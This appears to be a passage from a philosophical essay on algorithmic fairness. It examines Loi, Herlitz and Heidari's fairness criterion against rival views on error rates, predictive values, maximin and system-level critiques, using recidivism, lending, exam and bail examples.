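Loi, Herlitz and Heidari tested their approach on ProPublica's data about rearrests. They trained their own model to predict who would reoffend, and treated release as the advantage and the true label as the justifier. They argued that the main fairness issue was the detention of people who wouldn't reoffend, so they looked for the most accurate rule with equal false positive rates. The figures are averages over ten random splits of the data.

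| | No fairness requirement | Equal false positive rates |
|---|---|---|
| Detention threshold, African American defendants | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Detention threshold, Caucasian defendants | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| False positive rate, African American defendants | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| False positive rate, Caucasian defendants | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| Accuracy | 0.668 | 0.662 |

The fairer rule made only about six fewer correct decisions per thousand. But it achieved equality mostly by treating Caucasian defendants worse. For every 100 people in each group who wouldn't reoffend, it detained 5 fewer African Americans and 9 more Caucasians. It would also detain a Caucasian defendant with a predicted risk of 0.46 but release an African American defendant with the same risk.

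### Is equality the right goal?

Keeping the threshold of 0.51 for African American defendants and leaving the Caucasian threshold at 0.50 would avoid much of this harm. The false positive rates would be 0.30 and 0.21, respectively. This rule would be unfair under FEC, even though no African American defendant would be worse off than under the equal rule, fewer Caucasian defendants would be in jail, and accuracy would probably be slightly higher.

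Loi and colleagues suggest exploring an alternative version of FEC, called maximin, which maximises the advantage of the worst-off group. Maximin handles this case better. The worst-off group has a 70% chance of release under both the equal rule and the mixed one, so maximin gives no reason to detain the extra Caucasian defendants.

Baumann and colleagues treat equality as one of several possible "patterns of justice". Besides maximin, they discuss prioritarianism, which maximises total advantage but gives extra weight to the worst-off group, and sufficientarianism, which requires every group to reach some minimum and is unrelated to the statistical criterion of sufficiency. Separation and sufficiency both require equality between groups, so someone who replaces equality with one of these patterns can no longer derive either criterion in the same way.

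Their example is a cancer drug whose side effects are more common in a minority group. They measure health in disability-adjusted life years, where −1 is the loss of a year of full health. Over the next year, a treated patient without side effects scores 0, an untreated patient −0.4, and a treated patient with side effects −0.8. The drug is therefore worth taking only if the patient's chance of avoiding side effects is above 50%, and the hospital treats exactly the patients who meet this condition.

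This means treating a smaller share of the minority. To equalise treatment rates, the hospital would have to treat minority patients who can expect to be worse off with treatment, or refuse majority patients who can expect to benefit. Someone with a 40% chance of avoiding side effects would go from −0.4 to an expected −0.48 if treated. Doing both would make both groups worse off, which philosophers call levelling down.

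Part of the problem is that requiring equal treatment rates counts every treatment as a benefit, but requiring equality would still be a problem if we measured health instead. The hospital's original rule already gives each patient the best expected health that the predictions allow. The hospital could therefore equalise the groups' expected health only by making the majority worse off, whereas maximin would keep the original rule.

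Hertweck and colleagues argue that people can have equal claims without justice requiring equal outcomes, because equality may be achievable only by levelling down. Maximin can be very demanding, however. If the only aim were to protect defendants who wouldn't reoffend, the best rule would be to release everyone, so another consideration, such as public safety, has to limit maximin.

Hertweck and colleagues explore this conflict with German credit data, using the loan values above and comparing women and men who would repay. They assume the bank earns 10% interest on a repaid loan and loses the whole amount on a default, so it profits only from applicants with at least a 91% chance of repaying. The best rule for the worst-off group gives a loan to everyone who would repay, but it loses the bank money, as do most rules that offer the best available trade-offs between fairness and profit. They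 suggest choosing among the profitable ones, and say their framework gives no principled way to decide how much profit the bank should give up.

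## Rival views of fair prediction and the authors' replies

### One criterion for every case

Loi and colleagues hold that which criterion applies depends on the moral facts of the case. The philosopher Wilfried Hinsch (2026), in *Framing Computational Fairness and Non-Discrimination*, argues instead that procedural fairness between groups always requires equal predictive values.

The argument concerns the risk that a bank scoring loan applicants will wrongly flag a good borrower as bad. This risk shouldn't be higher for women than for men. One could measure it by the false positive rate, which is the share of good borrowers whom the bank flags, or by the share of flagged applicants who are good borrowers. Hinsch prefers the second measure because the first applies only to people known to be good borrowers, and a bank that knew who they were wouldn't need a score. The bank does know whom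 it has flagged, and under the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's principle of total evidence, a probability estimate should use all the available information.

Hinsch adds that unequal error rates may only reflect different base rates, so they don't show by themselves that the bank treated women worse. In 2023 Hinsch still used error rates as the measure of fairness, a view the new article calls mistaken. The article also warns that if both criteria were valid, companies could pick whichever suited them, a practice it calls "fairness shopping".

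One might object that people sometimes know more about themselves than the decision-maker does. An airline passenger who knows he isn't carrying a bomb can take the false positive rate as his own risk of a false alarm. Hinsch replies that the security staff can't be required to act on what only the passenger knows.

Hinsch doesn't discuss FEC, and Loi and colleagues published more than two years earlier, so their reply here is a reconstruction. They intend FEC as a test of a procedure, which people can apply once the true labels are known. It therefore doesn't matter that the bank lacked those labels when it decided. Calculating predictive values requires the same labels, since nobody can count the good borrowers among the flagged applicants without knowing which ones they were.

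The exam with Buddhist and Muslim students raises a bigger problem for Hinsch. There are three ways to measure a student's risk of getting an undeserved B.

| Share who get an undeserved B | Buddhists | Muslims |
|---|---|---|
| Of all students | 100 of 303 (33%) | 1 of 303 (0.3%) |
| Of students who deserve an A | 100 of 102 (98%) | 1 of 201 (0.5%) |
| Of students who get a B | 100 of 300 (33%) | 1 of 3 (33%) |

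Hinsch uses the last measure, the only one that is equal across groups. But it takes the Bs as given, and the Buddhists are complaining about how the grader assigns them. The first measure doesn't require knowing what a particular paper deserves, and it is a hundred times higher for Buddhists, even though they wrote only about half as many A papers.

Hinsch also requires predictions to be reasonably reliable, but that requirement doesn't explain the Buddhists' complaint, because the grades are equally reliable for both religions. Hinsch treats the effects of unequal error rates as a question of distributive justice, and so could still object to the results, but would have to call the grader procedurally fair to Buddhists, which is very hard to believe. Equal predictive values may be the right test for insurance premiums, but not for every procedure.

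### Fair predictors with unequal error rates

Long uses the two discussion sections to argue that unequal error rates aren't unfair in themselves. Filbert, who deserved an A but got a B in Section 2, complains that students who deserved an A were four times as likely to get a B there as in Section 1. Long replies that the grading procedure is the same and a B is equally reliable in both sections, so Filbert has no reason to wish he had been in Section 1. Long argues that if an inequality gives nobody a reason to prefer the other group, nobody can complain that it makes the procedure unfair.

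Long thinks equal error rates appeal to us because they resemble a fair lottery. Suppose 150 people are known to be short enough for a caving trip, and 30 of them have to stay behind. Each should have a 20% chance of missing out (Long's text mistakenly says 25%). But organisers who have to predict people's heights don't know who the 150 are. They can equalise the error rates only by using different thresholds for different groups.

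Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, gives a cleaner example. Each person gets a coin labelled with its exact chance of landing heads and then goes to one of two rooms at random. The predictor reads the label and predicts heads if the chance is above one half, and no other method can be expected to do as well.

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins (chance of heads) | 12 at 0.75, 8 at 0.125 | 10 at 0.6, 10 at 0.4 |
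| Coins that land heads | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Tails wrongly predicted as heads | 3 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Heads wrongly predicted as tails | 1 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Heads predictions that are right | 9 of 12 (75%) | 6 of 10 (60%) |
| Tails predictions that are right | 7 of 8 (88%) | 6 of 10 (60%) |

The predictor makes more mistakes in Room B because the coins there are closer to fair, not because of the base rates, which are equal. The predictor violates both separation and sufficiency, so if the example refutes equal error rates, it also refutes Hinsch's criterion. Hedden considers eleven criteria and rejects all but calibration within groups, which requires that, in each group, a proportion x of the people with risk score x turn out to be positive.

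Loi and colleagues reply to Long and Hedden in a footnote that discussion sections and rooms aren't socially salient groups, so these examples are compatible with the view that unequal error rates between salient groups are always unfair. This is logically correct, but the reply would be more convincing if making the groups salient changed our verdict.

Suppose that, with Long's numbers unchanged, everyone in Section 1 is Muslim and everyone in Section 2 is Buddhist. Filbert would still get a B if he were a Muslim who had handed in the same paper. But religion, unlike a discussion section, can influence what a student writes. Perhaps the grader undervalues a style that Buddhist schools teach. An equally good Muslim student would probably have written in a different style and received an A, so Filbert now has a reason to wish he had been in the other group. Hedden similarly concedes that race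 can influence people's features in a way that a room doesn't.

We can change the coin example in the same way. Let the rooms be two races, heads mean that someone deserves a scholarship, and the labels be the evidence in the application files. If the evidence happened to be less clear for one race in a single year, this needn't violate FEC, because Loi and colleagues are concerned with robust correlations. But if schools always kept worse records on one race, its deserving members would miss out 40% of the time, compared with 10% for the other race. That does seem unfair, even if the predictor makes perfect use of the files.

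Hedden could accept this and still call the predictor fair, because the fault might lie in the records or in how the scholarship committee uses the predictions. Hedden is mainly concerned with predictions, whereas FEC is a standard for decisions, so the two views conflict less than they seem to. In *On the advantages of distinguishing between predictive and allocative fairness*, Beigang recommends treating fair prediction and fair decision-making as separate problems.

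The reply therefore works fairly well against Long's examples of the sections and the rooms. But Loi and colleagues are wrong to suggest that Long uses only groups that aren't salient. In another of Long's examples, the organisers of a caving trip exclude anyone with a long stride, because tall people would be in danger. Men and women with the same stride are equally likely to be too tall. Yet the rule wrongly excludes 20 of the 100 women who are short enough for the trip, and 40 of the 80 men who are.

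Gender is clearly salient. If being short enough justifies a place on the trip, FEC implies that the rule is unfair to men. But equalising the error rates by changing the thresholds would require the organisers to turn away some women while accepting men with the same stride, who are just as likely to be too tall. Loi and colleagues could say that the unfairness is real but easily outweighed, or that the organisers should just measure people's heights. Still, this is a better counterexample than the ones they answer.

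Restricting the groups isn't a weakness of FEC alone, however. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* reports an argument by Hu (2025) that an imperfect score can't be calibrated for every group people belong to, so defenders of calibration may also have to say which groups count.

### When the bias has another cause

Loi and colleagues also respond to a case from Beigang's *Reconciling algorithmic fairness criteria* (2023). In this case, a predictor has a higher false positive rate for one ethnic group, but only because it is biased against young people and the group has more of them. Beigang thinks the predictor can be fair to the ethnic group, but Loi and colleagues think it is unfair to the group if the link between age and ethnicity is robust.

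Suppose the predictor wrongly flags 40% of harmless young people and 10% of harmless older people, whatever their ethnicity. If 75% of the harmless people in one ethnic group are young, compared with 25% in the other, the groups' false positive rates are 32.5% and 17.5%. The gap disappears if we compare only people of the same age. Statisticians call this kind of comparison matching. Beigang's doctoral thesis, *Causal models and algorithmic fairness* (2023), develops it and uses it to modify the criteria of equal error rates and equal predictive values so that they no longer conflict.

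Matching people by age would avoid the dilemma, but only by leaving the gap between 32.5% and 17.5% out of the test. On average, harmless members of the first group would still face nearly twice the risk of a false accusation that harmless members of the second group face. Under FEC, a difference in age can excuse this gap only if age is part of what justifies the outcome, and being young doesn't make anyone deserve a false accusation.

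The example isn't ideal, because age is arguably a salient trait too. If so, the predictor would fail FEC even if both ethnic groups had the same mix of ages. A cleaner example would be a bias against people who have recently moved house, in a society where one ethnic group moves more often. Many people would probably still see this as unfair to that group. American law has a related concept, disparate impact, for policies that burden a group disproportionately without treating its members differently because of their membership. Hedden notes that scholars disagree about whether this is a form of discrimination, so not everyone shares the intuition.

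The reply seems right that the cause of the inequality doesn't settle whether it matters, but the cause does matter for the remedy. A separate threshold for each ethnic group could equalise the two averages, but young people would still be worse off than older people in both groups, and harmless older people would face different risks depending on their ethnicity. Removing the age bias would solve both problems. Loi and colleagues don't say how long a correlation has to last to count as robust, and the age structure of a population can change within a few decades.

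### Group averages and individual chances

One could instead try to justify the statistical criteria by appealing to individuals. The philosopher John Broome holds that fairness requires satisfying people's claims in proportion to their strength. If there are too few kidneys for patients with equal claims, a lottery can at least give each an equal chance. Sune Holm (2023), in *The Fairness in Algorithmic Fairness*, applies this idea to predictions. For example, defendants who won't reoffend might have equal claims to release, and equal false positive rates would then seem to give them equal chances of it. Holm also argues that such claims must rest on actual outcomes rather than predictions. That would threaten the other half of FEC, which yields sufficiency only when the decision itself is the justifier.

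Castro and Loi (2023), in *The Fair Chances in Algorithmic Fairness*, reply that the criteria don't equalise anyone's chances. (Loi also co-wrote the paper on FEC.) They imagine a website that uses visitors' data to predict whether to show them advertisements in Spanish or English. The same data always produce the same prediction, so each visitor's chance of getting the wrong language is either zero or one, whatever the error rate for the visitor's group.

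The problem doesn't depend on determinism. Suppose that, among equally deserving people, Black men and white women have an 80% chance of a benefit, while Black women and white men have a 40% chance. If the four groups are the same size, the average chance is 60% for men, women, Black people and white people alike. Comparing chances by gender and race separately would therefore show no disparity, although a Black woman has half the chance of an equally deserving Black man.

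This refutes Holm's argument as Castro and Loi present it, but FEC uses group averages too. A court can satisfy FEC even if the evidence makes one innocent woman's conviction certain and another's impossible. Loi and colleagues acknowledge that FEC differs from Broome's standard. They say FEC concerns a person's prospects as a "generic member" of a group, and that Broome's standard is too strong to explain the statistical criteria because most algorithms don't decide at random.

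So FEC doesn't make Holm's mistake, but it also can't use Broome's justification. A lottery is fair to a patient because that patient gets the same chance as the others. The woman who was certain to be convicted doesn't benefit from innocent women doing as well as innocent men on average. Castro and Loi suggest that "statistical individuals", comparable to the average American, might have equal claims to equal chances. It is hard to see how someone who doesn't exist could have a claim, and Castro and Loi admit that the idea needs much more work.

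Hinsch makes a related objection to group fairness in general, arguing that moral claims belong primarily to persons and that it would be puzzling if a procedure could be unfair to a group without being unfair to any of its members.

Loi and colleagues have a partial answer. They count every undeserved B as an injustice, so unequal error rates that violate FEC always have real victims. But this doesn't explain why one Buddhist's complaint should be stronger because other Buddhists were also unlucky.

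Hinsch's own article may help here. Hinsch accepts there that people have a claim to their groups having a fair opportunity to advance their members' interests. If individuals can have claims about their group's position, a Buddhist student could reasonably object to a grader that keeps worsening it. Hinsch would call this a complaint about distributive justice, while Loi and colleagues would say it concerns procedural fairness. The label matters in practice if a regulator checks only whether procedures discriminate.

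Equal predictive values are averages too. Some flagged applicants are almost certain to default, while others are barely over the threshold, and under the principle of total evidence, the bank should distinguish between them. Hinsch's criterion therefore doesn't give each person an equal risk of error either.

### Applying the test

Even if FEC is the right principle, it may be hard to tell whether a procedure satisfies it. Loi and colleagues concede that the available data may never contain a true label that meets their conditions. The label may be biased, or nothing in the data may correspond to what matters morally. Judges who use COMPAS, for example, want to know who will commit a crime, but the data show only who was rearrested, and Long notes that racially biased policing probably distorts the relation between the two. If the police arrest an innocent person whom the program rated as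 high risk, the rating looks correct in the data. Biased policing can therefore make the false positive rate of the group it targets look lower than it is.

Loi, Herlitz and Heidari also concede that a rule which was fair over the past ten years may be unfair over the next ten, because populations change. Since nobody knows the true labels when the decision is made, it is normally possible to check whether a rule is fair only after its decisions have helped or harmed people. They set aside the problem of several algorithms acting together.

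Predictions can also change the outcomes they are about. Loi and colleagues say in a footnote that their theory isn't meant to solve this problem, but the problem affects their own example of cash for children who may leave school. Suppose again that 400 Black and 200 white children would leave without help, and that the city gives cash to 80% of each group. If the cash keeps half of the Black recipients and three quarters of the white ones in school, the records will look like this.

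| | Would leave without cash | Of these, given cash | Actually leave | Of these, given cash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black children | 400 | 320 (80%) | 240 | 160 (67%) |
| White children | 200 | 160 (80%) | 80 | 40 (50%) |

The city gave both groups the same chance of help, but in the records it appears to have favoured Black children. The relevant label is whether a child would have left without the cash, and the city can't observe that for children who received it. It would need a trial that withheld cash from some children at random, or another way to estimate the effect. Predictive values depend on the same labels, so these problems aren't a reason to prefer Hinsch's criterion.

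Narayanan (2025) makes a more radical criticism in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, an essay accepted for a book due in 2026. Narayanan, a computer scientist and co-author of the textbook that includes *Classification*, argues that we can learn little about what happens to people from an algorithm's statistical properties, because fairness belongs to the whole system of institutions and officials that makes the decisions.

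In one of the essay's examples, vendors of hiring software advertise that their products have passed audits for bias, but Narayanan knows of no vendor that has allowed an independent audit of whether its product predicts job performance. One video tool gave the same applicant a much higher score when journalists digitally added glasses or a bookshelf. Such tools are used mostly for low-paid jobs, and testing the fairness of one system at a time can't detect that pattern.

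When Kentucky introduced risk scores for bail, white defendants benefited more than Black ones. According to a 2018 study by Megan Stevenson that Narayanan quotes, the scores weren't more racially biased than the judges. Judges in mostly white rural counties responded by releasing many more people, while judges in racially mixed urban counties changed their decisions less. Within any one county, release rates rose by similar amounts for Black and white defendants. An audit of the algorithm alone would have missed that the disparity came from judges in different counties responding differently to the scores.

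This is a serious problem for the way Loi and colleagues apply FEC, because they assume that the decision matches the prediction, but it is less of a problem for the principle itself. We can treat Kentucky's whole bail system as the procedure and release as the advantage, then compare Black and white defendants with equal claims to release. If the difference between counties gives equally deserving Black defendants worse prospects, that is unfair under FEC, just as it is when a bias against young people burdens an ethnic group.

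Narayanan also doubts that officials can state their goals in advance, which is the first step in applying FEC. The essay draws on the political scientist Charles Lindblom, who argued in 1959 that administrators discover how they rank competing values only by choosing between specific policies. The essay still calls for ways to make algorithms' goals explicit and open to public debate. FEC could help, because applying it requires saying what justifies unequal treatment.

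A deeper disagreement is about what to do when a procedure fails the test. Loi and colleagues conclude that the procedure is unfair. Narayanan and his textbook co-authors regard fairness metrics as diagnostics, which may reveal discrimination somewhere in the system but should never serve as constraints to satisfy. The Kentucky case supports at least part of this view. Different score thresholds for Black and white defendants might have narrowed the statewide gap, but they would have created a new inequality within each county without changing the judges' habits.
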